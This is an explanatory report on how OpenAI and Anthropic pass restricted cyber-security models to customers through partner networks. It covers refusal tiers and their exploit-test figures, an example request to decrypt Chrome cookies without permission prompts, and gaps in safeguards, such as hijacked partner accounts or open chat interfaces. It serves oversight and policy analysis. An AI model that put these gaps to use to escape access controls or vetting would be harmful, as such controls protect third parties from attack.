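# Distributing Dual-Use AI Through Partner Networks: Vetting, Oversight and Responsibility

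## What is a partner network, and what does it pass on?

A partner network is the group of outside companies through which the developer of an AI model reaches its customers. The developer trains the model and sets the terms on which others may use it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both run such networks. A partner is an organisation that the developer has approved to deliver its models, or services built on them, to others. The end customer is the organisation or person that the partner's product or service ultimately serves. A hospital group that hires a consultancy to build a records assistant on Claude is an end customer. So is a shopkeeper whose accounting software uses a model to draft invoices, even if the shopkeeper has never heard of the model.

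Large software companies have long sold through partners, but the arrangement raises new questions here largely because some AI models have dual-use capability, meaning an ability that serves both protection and attack. The standard example in cyber security is finding and proving software vulnerabilities. Suppose a model scans the code of a file-transfer program, finds that an over-long file name overwrites memory it should not touch, and writes a short script that uses the flaw to take control of a test machine. The company that maintains the program can use the script to confirm that the flaw is real, judge how urgent the repair is, and check afterwards whether the repair worked. A criminal can use the same script to break into any machine whose owner has not yet installed the repair. Because the script is identical in both cases, the model's developer cannot tell protection from attack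 by the output alone. It also has to know who is asking and whether the owner of the target has agreed.

For this reason, developers keep some models back from general sale. A restricted model is a model, or a version with fewer refusals, that a developer offers only to approved users. Some partners have had access to restricted models since 2026, but most of what partner networks pass on is ordinary commercial access. The restricted programmes developed alongside channels that developers had built for ordinary business reasons.

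### Why developers sell through others

The most obvious reason for a developer to use partners is that it has few staff of its own. In *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion* (Millward, 2026), Steve Corfield, Anthropic's head of partnerships, says the company has a small head count and plans to grow through partners, giving them as much autonomy as it can. This is a sensible commercial aim, but it also means that, for many customers, the people who know what the model is used for will not work for Anthropic.

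Many customers lack the expertise to build and run AI systems themselves. In May 2026 Anthropic and three investment firms set up a separate services company for mid-sized businesses, and Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems as examples of firms without the engineers for this work. Getting a model to answer questions in a demonstration is fairly easy, but connecting it to internal documents and customer records, with security controls around it, is harder, as Channel Insider's *Anthropic Launches Claude Partner Network with $100M Fund* (2026) explains. Consultancies already do that kind of work, often for the same clients.

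Existing contracts can also speed up a purchase. A large company may need months to approve a new supplier, but far less time to add a product to an agreement it already has with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which offer Claude. ChannelLife's *Anthropic commits USD $100m to Claude partner push* (2026) adds that some buyers have internal rules on where their data may be stored, which a cloud supplier they already use may satisfy. The same article describes Anthropic's plan to support partners' sales work in markets abroad, where the partner's staff know the language and the buyers.

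### The channels

"Partner" covers companies that do very different things. The table compares six channels by what the partner passes on, who holds the credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let a person or a program send requests to the model) and who has the contract with the end customer. It shows the usual arrangement, but individual contracts depart from it.

| Channel | What it passes on | Who holds the credentials | Who has the contract with the end customer |
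|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Direct model access, on the host's own platform | The end customer, through its account with the host | The cloud host; the customer often accepts the developer's terms as well |
| Consultancy or systems integrator | Advice and a working system, sometimes only results | Usually the end customer; the consultancy, if it runs the system itself | The consultancy for its work; the developer or cloud host for the model |
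| Software vendor that embeds the model | A product feature | The vendor | The vendor |
| Managed service provider | A service that the provider runs, or an account that it administers | Usually the provider, sometimes jointly with the customer | The provider |
| Reseller | An account, or model access on a cloud host | Usually the end customer, once the account is open | The reseller for the sale; often the developer or host for the terms of use |
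| Gateway | Direct model access, through the gateway's own connection | The gateway holds the developer's key; the customer holds a key to the gateway | The gateway |

A cloud host is a cloud company that serves a developer's model to its own customers from its own platform, as Amazon does with its Bedrock service. A systems integrator connects new software to the systems a client already has, and a managed service provider runs a client's computer systems for a regular fee. A reseller buys access to a model, or to a product containing one, and sells it on, with or without the developer's permission. A gateway, sometimes called a model router, passes customers' requests directly to the models of one or more developers, so a programmer can switch between models without opening an account with each company. Resellers and gateways count as partners here only if the developer has approved them,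 though customers may find it hard to tell which ones are approved.

Another arrangement, output-only access, overlaps with those in the table. The partner operates the model and the end customer receives only the results. For example, a security firm might run a model over a client's code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The client never writes a prompt or holds a key, so it cannot use the model on a third party's code, although it can still misuse the information in the list. A feature in a vendor's product may come close to output-only access, but if the feature is an open text box, the customer has something closer to direct access.

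### Advising on a model and controlling access to it

For oversight, the most important difference between partners is whether they only advise customers or also control their access to the model. An adviser helps the customer choose a use for the model, designs the system and trains the staff. The customer signs its own agreement with the developer or a cloud host and holds its own access keys. It therefore keeps its access if the adviser leaves, and the adviser can't cut it off for later using the model for something the adviser would have refused to build. A partner that controls access holds or issues the keys, so it can turn a customer away at the start or cut it off later. Depending on how it has built the service, it may also be able to see the customer's requests.

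The most limited kind of partner only makes introductions. Under Anthropic's *Referral Partner Program Terms and Conditions* (2025), a referral partner sends interested buyers to Anthropic and earns a fee when they sign a contract. The buyer then deals directly with Anthropic, so the partner helps make the sale but does not stand between the developer and the buyer.

Resellers fall between the two. CloudKeeper, a company that helps businesses control their cloud spending, became an authorised reseller of Claude in February 2026. According to TechIntelPro's *CloudKeeper Named Authorized Anthropic Reseller* (2026), it handles purchasing, billing and support, while the models run on Amazon Bedrock. It therefore has commercial leverage over the customer, but the customer's requests go to Amazon's platform. CloudKeeper had to apply for the role, and SMEStreet's *CloudKeeper named Authorized Anthropic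 Reseller* places it in a select group of Amazon's partners approved to resell the models. *CloudKeeper Achieves Select Partner Tier in the Claude Partner Network Services Track* (2026) reports that the company also gained a place in Anthropic's programme for service firms in November. The same firm can therefore both advise customers and sell them access, and its title in a partner directory will not show which it did for a given customer.

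### The Claude Partner Network

Anthropic launched the Claude Partner Network on 12 March 2026. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Invests $100Mn in Claude Partner Network as SaaSpocalypse Fears Grip IT* reported a $100 million commitment, which Anthropic described as a first allocation, for 2026. CRN's *Anthropic Pours $100 Million Into Claude Partner Network In Channel Push* reported that a large part goes directly to partners for training, sales and joint marketing. Anthropic also planned to make its own partner team five times larger. Any organisation that brings Claude to market may apply, and membership is free.

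The number of applicants to Anthropic's partner network shows how many firms would like to sell Claude-related work, but it is a poor guide to how many Anthropic has examined. *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that more than 40,000 firms had applied by 3 June. Karl Kadon, who runs the partner programme, described the same 40,000 as companies that had shown interest, in an interview for CRN's *Anthropic Targets Enterprise AI Growth With Services Partner Track, Outcome-Based Incentives*. The new track for service firms opened with a little over 100 launch partners. By the end of August, Millward reported, about 42,000 companies had registered, but Anthropic had certified people at fewer than 2,000 of them, or less than one in twenty.

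OpenAI's network is younger and lists far fewer firms. It went live in July 2026 and is open to integrators, managed service providers, advisers and consultants (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI’s Inaugural Partner Network Is Officially Live; What Partners Need To Know*). Four months later it had about 2,500 partners and $150 million behind it (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI Partner Network Hits 2,500 Partners And 300K Badges*). Comparing that partner count with Anthropic's 42,000 would be misleading, since Anthropic's figure includes every firm that has registered.

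A firm's rank in Anthropic's network depends on its number of staff with a current certificate, customers for whom it has put Claude into regular use, and customers willing to praise it in public. Select, the lowest full tier, requires ten certified staff, deployments for two customers in the past year and one published customer story. Global Premier, the highest, requires 1,000 certified staff, deployments for 100 customers across at least three regions, 15 stories and a joint business plan. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Updates Partner Program As Enterprise AI Adoption Grows* (2026), Kadon told the Wall Street Journal that not just anybody can call themselves an Anthropic partner. The thresholds support that claim as far as experience goes, but they measure activity. A firm gets no credit for turning away a doubtful client, while each client for whom it deploys Claude counts towards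 the next tier.

### What the certificate tests

Certification is the part of the programme that tests individuals. The number of certified consultants grew from 10,000 in June to about 75,000 at the end of August. There are four exams: one for general business users, one for developers, and two for architects who design whole systems. Anthropic's *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* stresses that candidates sit the exams under supervision and must prove their identity. Each exam lasts two hours and is multiple-choice, with some questions based on a working scenario.

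The original exam, Architect Foundations, is almost entirely technical. The *Prerequisites & Exam Guide* from Uniqus, a partner firm that prepares its own staff for the exam, lists the weights. Designing agents, which are programs in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, makes up 27 per cent. Configuring Anthropic's coding tool and writing prompts make up 20 per cent each, tool design 18 per cent, and handling context and reliability 15 per cent. Some of this is relevant to safety. Candidates learn to give an agent only the tools it needs, and to enforce important rules in code because a model may not follow a written instruction. The syllabus does not cover how developers train models to behave safely.

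The other exams cover a little more. Tutorials Dojo's *CCAO-F Claude Certified Associate Foundations Study Guide* (2026) lists governance, risk and responsible use as 15 per cent of the exam for business users. Under that heading it includes privacy, bias, and recognising tasks that need a human expert or should not involve AI at all. Udemy, which sells training courses, lists security as a subject of the developer exam, and Anthropic includes governance in the advanced architect exam.

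So the certificate covers more than technical skill, but the rest is mostly about careful use by people who mean well. The outlines from Uniqus and Tutorials Dojo contain nothing on checking who a client is, or on noticing that a supposed security test targets somebody else's network. Both are guides for candidates, written outside Anthropic, and the exams may well include a question or two that they miss. Candidates accept Anthropic's Usage Policy, its rules on what people may do with Claude, when they register, but this is weaker evidence than answering questions on those rules.

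Certification is also limited because the certificate belongs to the employee, who keeps it when changing jobs. Anthropic's *Certification policies* warn that it "isn't a guarantee of your skills". The firm's own obligations come from its contract, Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement*, which incorporates the company's policies and programme guide and binds the firm whether or not anyone there has passed an exam.

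### Reach and distance

A single sale can involve several of these companies. Westcon-Comstor, a distributor that supplies other technology sellers, has signed a reseller agreement with Anthropic. Its partners can now offer Claude from Amazon's Bedrock catalogue, according to Westcon-Comstor's *Bringing Anthropic’s Claude to the channel through AWS*. A business that buys this way is separated from Anthropic by a local reseller, the distributor and Amazon. If the buyer is a software vendor that builds Claude into a product, its customers are one step further removed.

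Each added link in the chain extends the developer's reach, because a local reseller knows businesses that Anthropic's own staff would never have met. It also moves the final user further from the developer. That distance hardly matters for invoice software, but it matters for a model that can prove a vulnerability exists, because whether the user is repairing a system or breaking into it depends on who they are and whose permission they have. Someone in the chain has to know both, and the developer has to be able to find out whether they do.

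## How do partners get and use restricted cyber models?

OpenAI first vetted users itself, and only later let partners bring its less restricted models to others. In February 2026 it began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes as a framework based on identity and trust. The company had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it considered its most capable yet in cyber security. It had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and had added automatic monitors to detect signs of suspicious activity. These precautions also hindered honest work, because a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may come from a defender or an attacker. Knowing a user's identity does not reveal their intent, but it lets OpenAI hold them to account.

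OpenAI then added more access levels and gave customers at the highest levels GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with extra training for security work. In May it launched Daybreak, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* describes as a way for security professionals to use OpenAI's models with many of the usual filters removed. Trusted Access for Cyber is now part of Daybreak and is called Daybreak Access.

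### The Blue and Red tiers

Daybreak Access has had two tiers since 10 August. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence, such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins and checking that fixes work. Daybreak Red is for work that resembles an attack. The main example is penetration testing, in which a hired team tries to break into a client's systems to show what a real intruder could reach. Individuals can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red.

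OpenAI uses filters around its model to screen security requests, and the model is also trained to refuse some requests itself. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the Blue tier removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship general-purpose model, but kept the trained refusals. The Red tier added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained to refuse less often and to do better at specialised tasks, such as finding unknown flaws and combining several into one working attack.

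The gap between the tiers is very wide for the most attack-like requests. In OpenAI's internal test, which included requests to get past a login and gain higher privileges on a machine, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of requests with ordinary access and 2.0 per cent with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent. One of OpenAI's examples asks for a Mac program that decrypts Chrome's stored cookies without triggering the system's permission prompts. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to help, and Sol refused even with Blue access.

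GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead in skill is less clear. It did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in). It did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. In a harder exploit test capped at 300 steps, Sol with Blue access performed best. These are all OpenAI's own measurements, but they suggest that Red mainly gives a firm a model that doesn't refuse the work.

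The tiers have also changed since August. The table shows how OpenAI described them at the end of November. Sol, Luna, Terra and Astra are general-purpose models, and those with "Cyber" in their names are specialised.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary refusals, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
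| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Ordinary refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | Existing users only, until OpenAI withdraws it in February 2027 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | All approved organisations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Only organisations with a separate approval for this model |

In August, Blue users could have the filters lifted on OpenAI's leading general-purpose model, but by the end of November they needed Red approval to get fewer refusals from the newest models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, drawing on TechCrunch, reports that security researchers complain the limits on Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download other models and strip out the safeguards.

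Access within Red now varies more too. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and released it first to a limited number of Red customers. A security company that advertises its use of Daybreak Red may therefore have OpenAI's strongest cyber model or an older one.

### Permission to serve clients

Approval for Blue or Red does not allow a company to use the models on behalf of its clients. OpenAI's terms for direct users bar them from reselling access, passing other people's requests through it or building it into a product for customers. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* extends the ban to security services that a company offers to outsiders. A security firm with direct approval can therefore search its own software for flaws, but it cannot sell the same search to a hospital. Direct users may test systems they do not own if the owner has expressly agreed. A commercial penetration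 tester needs both that agreement and OpenAI's permission to use the model in a service it sells.

OpenAI launched the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program for such firms on 22 June. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) displays the logos of 28 companies, including large consultancies, security software makers and specialist testing firms. Partners could use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in the products and services they sold. OpenAI recommended this model for most defensive work and reserved the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber for verified defenders whose work required it.

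The 10 August expansion changed the available models more than the membership. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names sixteen firms, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, and all sixteen were already among the 28 from June. Approved partners could now use Blue or Red for their customers, depending on the work. This was a considerable step because it let partners use a model trained for exploit work on a client's live systems, if the contract permitted it.

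By early September OpenAI was calling its partner group the Daybreak Defense Network. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that members announced more than 35 products and services on 3 September. These did not all reach customers at once. Cisco, for example, was still validating the models in its scanners at the start of December, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools* reports that Check Point, another security vendor, planned to start with tightly controlled defensive uses and add more as it confirmed that its protections against misuse worked.

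Many organisations still deal with OpenAI directly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. Direct users include government bodies, and OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* mentions access for NATO's communications agency and the European Union's cyber agency. The partner programme is mainly useful to organisations that lack the staff to run a restricted cyber model themselves or would rather buy its results from a supplier they already have.

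### From application to launch

A firm joins the network in four stages, which OpenAI calls apply, connect, build and launch. The firm first fills in a form, which OpenAI reviews. If the firm's planned uses suit the programme, OpenAI contacts it to begin discussions. The firm then builds and tests its product or service with help from OpenAI's engineers, who also help with safeguards and controls. At launch, the firm makes it available to customers. Applying does not guarantee a place in the programme, access to a model or a launch date.

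OpenAI probably gets its best view of what a partner intends to do during the build stage. Its engineers can see which requests a product will send to the model, what data will go with them and what the customer will get back. They can ask for changes while changes are still easy to make. But they are also there to help the partner bring the product to market, unlike an outside examiner, whose only task is to find faults.

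OpenAI's public outline ends at launch, with no later stage for renewing a partner's approval. Security products usually change a good deal after release. A partner might add a new function or switch to a model that refuses less. OpenAI's contracts may well require a new review in such cases, but customers cannot tell from the outline.

### Product integration and managed service

Partners can give customers the models' abilities in two ways. One is product integration, in which the partner builds the model into software the customer already uses and limits which tasks the software will send to it. CrowdStrike, for instance, uses OpenAI's cyber models in a Falcon feature that assesses risks in a customer's cloud systems and suggests repairs. Elastic has added them to the tools security teams use to sort through alerts, so customers don't need to set up their own model.

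In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the results. SentinelOne's experts use the model to analyse risky code, malicious software and evidence of a break-in. Palo Alto Networks offers an analysis in which Unit 42, its team of security specialists, looks for exposed systems, tests whether an attacker could exploit them and ranks the repairs. The customer may never see the requests the specialists send to the model.

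In practice, managed services and product integrations differ mainly in whether a person at the partner stands between the customer and the model. In a managed service, a consultant can question an odd instruction before acting on it. If a client asks for a test of a web address that seems to belong to a competitor, the consultant can first check who owns it. In a product integration, a customer's request may reach the model without anyone at the partner seeing it, so the partner has to anticipate misuse when it designs the product. For example, the product could accept only the addresses of machines on which the customer has installed the partner's software.

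Some services combine automation with human review. Sophos uses the models in its Managed Risk service to check whether an attacker could use a suspected route into a customer's systems. The model gives evidence for each verdict, and Sophos' analysts review the repair. Proofpoint's automated agent investigates alerts and recommends what to do next, but people control the steps that follow. To judge how closely people supervise the model in such a service, a customer would need to know which steps a person must approve and which run automatically.

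### Keeping the model with the partner

Both routes follow the programme's central rule of output-only access: only the approved partner can use the restricted model, and the customer gets a result such as a finding or a repair. Milan Patel, who heads managed detection and response at Sophos, makes the commercial case in Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings*, saying the arrangement brings strong defence to organisations that could not deploy the models on their own.

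The rule also improves safety. Suppose a regional bank hires a partner to test its online banking site. If the bank held its own key to a Red model, a dishonest employee could use it to attack another bank. Under the partner programme, the employee has only a report about the bank's own site. OpenAI also has fewer accounts to check, since one approved partner may serve hundreds of customers. If something goes wrong, OpenAI can cut off the partner's account without tracing each customer's key.

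The results can still be dangerous even if the client never gets the key. A good test report explains how to reproduce each flaw, because the client's engineers need to see the problem before they can fix it. A report on a flaw in the bank's own code is of little use against anyone else, but if the flaw is in a commercial product that thousands of companies run, the bank now has instructions for attacking all of them until the maker releases a fix. A partner can reduce this risk by reporting such a flaw to the maker first and giving the client only the steps it needs to protect itself in the meantime.

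Output-only access also makes the partner's own security more important. The partner's staff can use the model directly, which the customer cannot, and in a large consultancy there may be many of them working for many clients at once. A criminal who took over one of their accounts would gain access to a permissive model and perhaps to details of the client systems being tested. The partner therefore has to know which employees are using the model, for which client and against which machines.

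### Which safeguards are fixed?

In its August announcement, OpenAI says that safeguards "can include" checks on who is using the model, a defined scope for each test, records of use, monitoring, and human supervision, depending on the type of work. A defined scope is a written list of the systems the partner may test and the actions it may take. The wording does not commit OpenAI or its partners to any of these safeguards in a given case. Help Net Security also concluded that no fixed set applies everywhere and that the controls a customer gets depend on the contract.

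Some variation is reasonable because a product that explains security alerts poses less danger than a team that breaks into a hospital's network, and a product that does no testing has no need for a testing scope. OpenAI could still set a minimum for every partner, such as keeping a record of which customer each request served, and then add stricter duties for Red.

OpenAI has said it is working on common standards. When it launched the programme in June, it promised to work with its partners to strengthen safeguards, monitoring and abuse prevention. ReliaQuest, a security company that joined in July, is to contribute to standards on safety, misuse and monitoring, according to Verdict's *ReliaQuest, OpenAI partner to expedite enterprise AI cyber defence*. Partners' advice is worth having because they know how security work is done in practice, but strict rules would also burden them.

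By 2 December, this work had not produced a fixed minimum in OpenAI's public description of the network. In that description, OpenAI asks for bounded and authorised workflows with safeguards, monitoring, human review and expert judgement. This wording is firmer than "can include", but OpenAI does not specify there how long partners must keep records, when a person must approve an action or what proof of ownership clients must provide. The agreements that partners sign may be stricter.

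The published rules for direct users are much more specific. A company that applies for Daybreak has to pass a business check run by Persona, an identity-verification firm, before OpenAI makes its own assessment. For Red access, it must enforce single sign-on, which makes staff log in through the company's central account system. To use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface, it must normally also list the network addresses its requests will come from. Individuals with Blue access need a physical security key, according to OpenAI's guide for applicants. Even after approval, the reduced refusals stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular users or projects.

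Partners reach Blue and Red through Daybreak Access too, so many of these checks may apply to their own accounts. That would give OpenAI some assurance about who is logging in at the partner, but not about whether the partner had asked its client to prove ownership of the systems under test.

### Anthropic's restricted model and the cloud hosts

Anthropic controls access mainly by model, releasing Claude Fable generally and limiting Claude Mythos to approved users. Restricted access began in April 2026 as Project Glasswing, and reports in December described a Cyber Verification Program as its replacement. OpenAI also has separate cyber models, but it varies how often a single general-purpose model refuses as well, depending on who is using it and whether they have turned on Daybreak.

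Both developers now offer restricted models through Amazon Bedrock, which complicates the rule that access stays with the partner. Mythos 5.2 is available there alongside Fable 5.2, and OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue and GPT-5.6 Cyber under Daybreak Red. A cloud host's customers use the model directly and write their own requests, with no consultant or security product limiting what they ask.

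For this reason the developer needs to approve the user even when another company runs the platform. To use Daybreak on Bedrock, a customer asks its Amazon account team for access, but OpenAI must also approve the customer, and buying the service does not guarantee approval. A company that hires a Daybreak partner could therefore receive only results, but the same company could use a cyber model directly if it qualifies for Daybreak through Amazon.

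### The SonicWall chain

SonicWall shows how a model's results might reach many companies when only one has access to the model. The company, which provides network security for small and mid-sized businesses, joined OpenAI's Daybreak programme in July. Salivio (2026), in *SonicWall joins OpenAI Daybreak for SME cyber defence*, reports that SonicWall sells only through other companies and has more than 17,000 partners, including resellers, distributors and service providers. SonicWall's arrangement with OpenAI does not make these partners members of Daybreak.

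SonicWall planned to use GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, to help manage security policies, sort threats by urgency and suggest repairs. It intended to add these functions to the tools that managed service providers already use to look after their clients. If it carries out the plan, then in a typical chain SonicWall will use the model, the providers will use tools with these functions, and the clients will receive the providers' services.

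| Link in the chain | What it receives |
|---|---|
| SonicWall | Use of GPT-5.5 under its agreement with OpenAI |
| Distributor or reseller | SonicWall products to sell |
| Managed service provider | New functions in the SonicWall tools it uses for its clients |
| Small or mid-sized business | Security work by its provider, with help from those functions |

A dental practice might pay a local firm to look after its network. If SonicWall's software notices a series of failed logins, it sends the details to GPT-5.5, which rates the threat as urgent and suggests blocking the source. A technician at the local firm then approves the change. Only SonicWall has access to GPT-5.5. The technician gets a recommendation and the practice gets a safer network, but the reseller that supplied the equipment gets nothing from the model.

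How much control SonicWall keeps depends on how it builds the functions. If the technician can only accept or reject a proposed rule for the dental practice's firewall, they can't use the function to investigate somebody else's network. The technician can already change that firewall, so the suggestion adds little risk. If SonicWall instead offered a chat window that accepted any question, staff at thousands of service providers could put their own requests to the model through SonicWall's account. SonicWall would need to check those requests almost as carefully as if the staff had their own keys.

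## Who benefits when restricted models go through partners?

Partners can help small organisations that lack the resources to use a restricted model safely themselves. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) explains that water systems, electricity providers and local governments have long been short of money, staff and time for cyber security. A town council with one computer technician might well pass an identity check, but it would still need someone to set up the model, tell real flaws from false alarms, test repairs without cutting off the phones, and guard its access to a model that can write working exploits. A security firm can do this work for hundreds of councils with one trained team.

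Partners also know their customers' systems, and Help Net Security gives this as the argument for routing the models through them. A flaw on the server that runs the payroll is more urgent than the same flaw on a spare test machine, and the firm that already monitors the network can tell the two apart. With output-only access, the results can also reach far more organisations than the model does.

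All this assumes that the partner acts promptly on the model's recommendations. ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, surveyed companies that manage IT systems for others. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that 45 per cent of them took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, and 43 per cent ran no security assessment over a full year. The survey was not about OpenAI's or Anthropic's partners, but in a chain like SonicWall's, firms of this kind are the closest to the customer.

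### What public agencies found

The clearest published results come from public bodies. In November 2026, ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects the EU institutions' own networks, reported on their review of 27 software projects using several frontier models (the most advanced available), including OpenAI's. According to OpenAI, the projects' maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95 per cent of them, about 84, as genuine. Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026) gives the same figures.

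Such a high rate matters because each false report wastes a maintainer's time. But it covers only the issues that maintainers assessed, and OpenAI's summary omits how many still await assessment, how serious the confirmed ones were and which model found them. ENISA also used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run, and fixes are available for all four.

*Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited. Immediate update recommended* (2026), by Poland's national incident response team, CERT Polska, reports six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. An attacker could combine two of them to take full control of a device through its remote-login service, and attackers had been doing so since at least 2 September. Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication*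 reports that a scan on 5 September found at least 122,500 MikroTik devices with that service reachable, but the scan did not check how many were vulnerable. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had seen.

The models needed a lot of human help. CERT Polska's researchers built an isolated laboratory, wrote rules for safe testing and chose where to look. The models then set up test machines, compared software versions and wrote scripts to confirm suspected flaws. The researchers checked every suspected flaw on a real system, repeated the test on a clean machine and judged how much harm the flaw could do. They found that preparation and checking took the most labour, even with the automation. The British government had a similar experience in hackathons that found more than 400 flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities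 in AI Hackathons* reports that the best results came from giving models narrow tasks inside a structured process.

ENISA, CERT-EU and CERT Polska all had direct access and their own specialists. Their findings are good evidence of what the models can do when skilled people use them, but not of what delivery through a partner adds. They do support part of the case for partners, since a dental practice could never build a laboratory like CERT Polska's. They do not show whether a commercial partner would check its findings as carefully for a client on a fixed monthly fee.

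### Results for partners' customers

Neither OpenAI's descriptions of its partner programme nor the coverage by Help Net Security and TechRepublic includes measured results from partners' customers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) quotes an executive at the security company Zscaler, who says OpenAI's technology helps it find vulnerabilities "at machine speed", but this is a vendor's praise for a tool it uses itself. Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks team, reports 14,090 confirmed vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects after two months of work. That is a large number, but it counts flaws in public code and doesn't measure repairs on customers' machines.

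A more useful figure would be how long customers took to fix a serious flaw before and after their supplier added the model, compared with similar customers who kept the older service. Security firms probably already hold much of this data, because their services include tracking flaws until they are fixed.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows why repairs are the right measure. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, analysed the project's public records in November, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports his figures.

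| Stage | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Found, by Anthropic's count | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Validated as real, with duplicates removed | 5,276 |
| Publicly fixed | 217 |

The fixes amount to about 0.6 per cent of the first figure and 4 per cent of the validated flaws. Some repairs may not have reached the ledger yet, but there is also a shortage of people. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The quality of the reports also varied. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low-severity flaws.

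A partner working for a paying client can handle findings better than a volunteer maintainer, because it can discard weak ones and help install the repairs. This advantage disappears when the flaw is in an open-source component, because the partner must then report it to the same volunteer as everyone else. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Infosecurity Magazine that maintainers used to struggle mainly with poor findings but now face a flood of genuine ones. Partners that search for flaws without helping to write the fixes will add to that flood.

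### Daybreak for Frontline Defenders

Commercial partners look for customers who can pay. On 3 September OpenAI announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, a programme for those who often cannot. It commits $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support, with priority for water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that the support consists of credits, access and training, with no cash. Credits cost OpenAI only what it spends on running the models, and a utility cannot use them to hire an engineer, so the programme is probably worth less than a cash grant of the same size.

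OpenAI has recognised that cheap access alone won't solve the staffing problem. It is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which shares threat information and other defences among thousands of American public bodies. A first group of public-sector and water-system staff will get guided training and practical help with checking findings and organising repairs. The pilot may be more informative than the billion-dollar headline, because it tests whether small teams can use these models at all. If they can't, there would be a stronger case for having partners run the models for them. The application form for credits already mentions partner services, though OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying does not guarantee funding or access.

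OpenAI wants recipients to use up the credits within about six months, by early March 2027. This suits an urgent push to clear old flaws, but utilities will still need security work afterward, and any that have rebuilt their routines around Daybreak will have to pay for it or give it up. OpenAI says its ultimate goal is to fix vulnerabilities faster, but its target measures spending, so it could reach the billion without any vulnerabilities being fixed.

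### Large vendors and smaller rivals

The partner programme also affects competition among security firms. A five-person testing firm without partner approval cannot offer clients what Accenture or IBM can, so it may lose work to them even if its testers are better. OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* invites firms to combine its models with their own products and customer relationships, and large vendors have the most of both. OpenUK, which represents the open technology industry, says companies responding to AI-found flaws through this kind of commercial programme "narrow access in order to widen protection".

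OpenAI can reply that each extra partner lets more people use a permissive model, and that its network includes specialists such as SpecterOps as well as large companies. Smaller firms also have alternatives. Unit 42 found that nearly every model it tried, including open-weight models that anyone can download and run, could find real vulnerabilities. However, criminals can also use any open-weight model that is good enough for a small testing firm, which complicates the case for the programme.

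Security is a reason to demand good controls from every partner, but not to favour large firms. A small firm with three trained testers and complete records may be easier to supervise than a consultancy with thousands of staff. If OpenAI published its admission standard and a deadline for decisions, such a firm would at least know what it had to do to compete.

### Countries that wait

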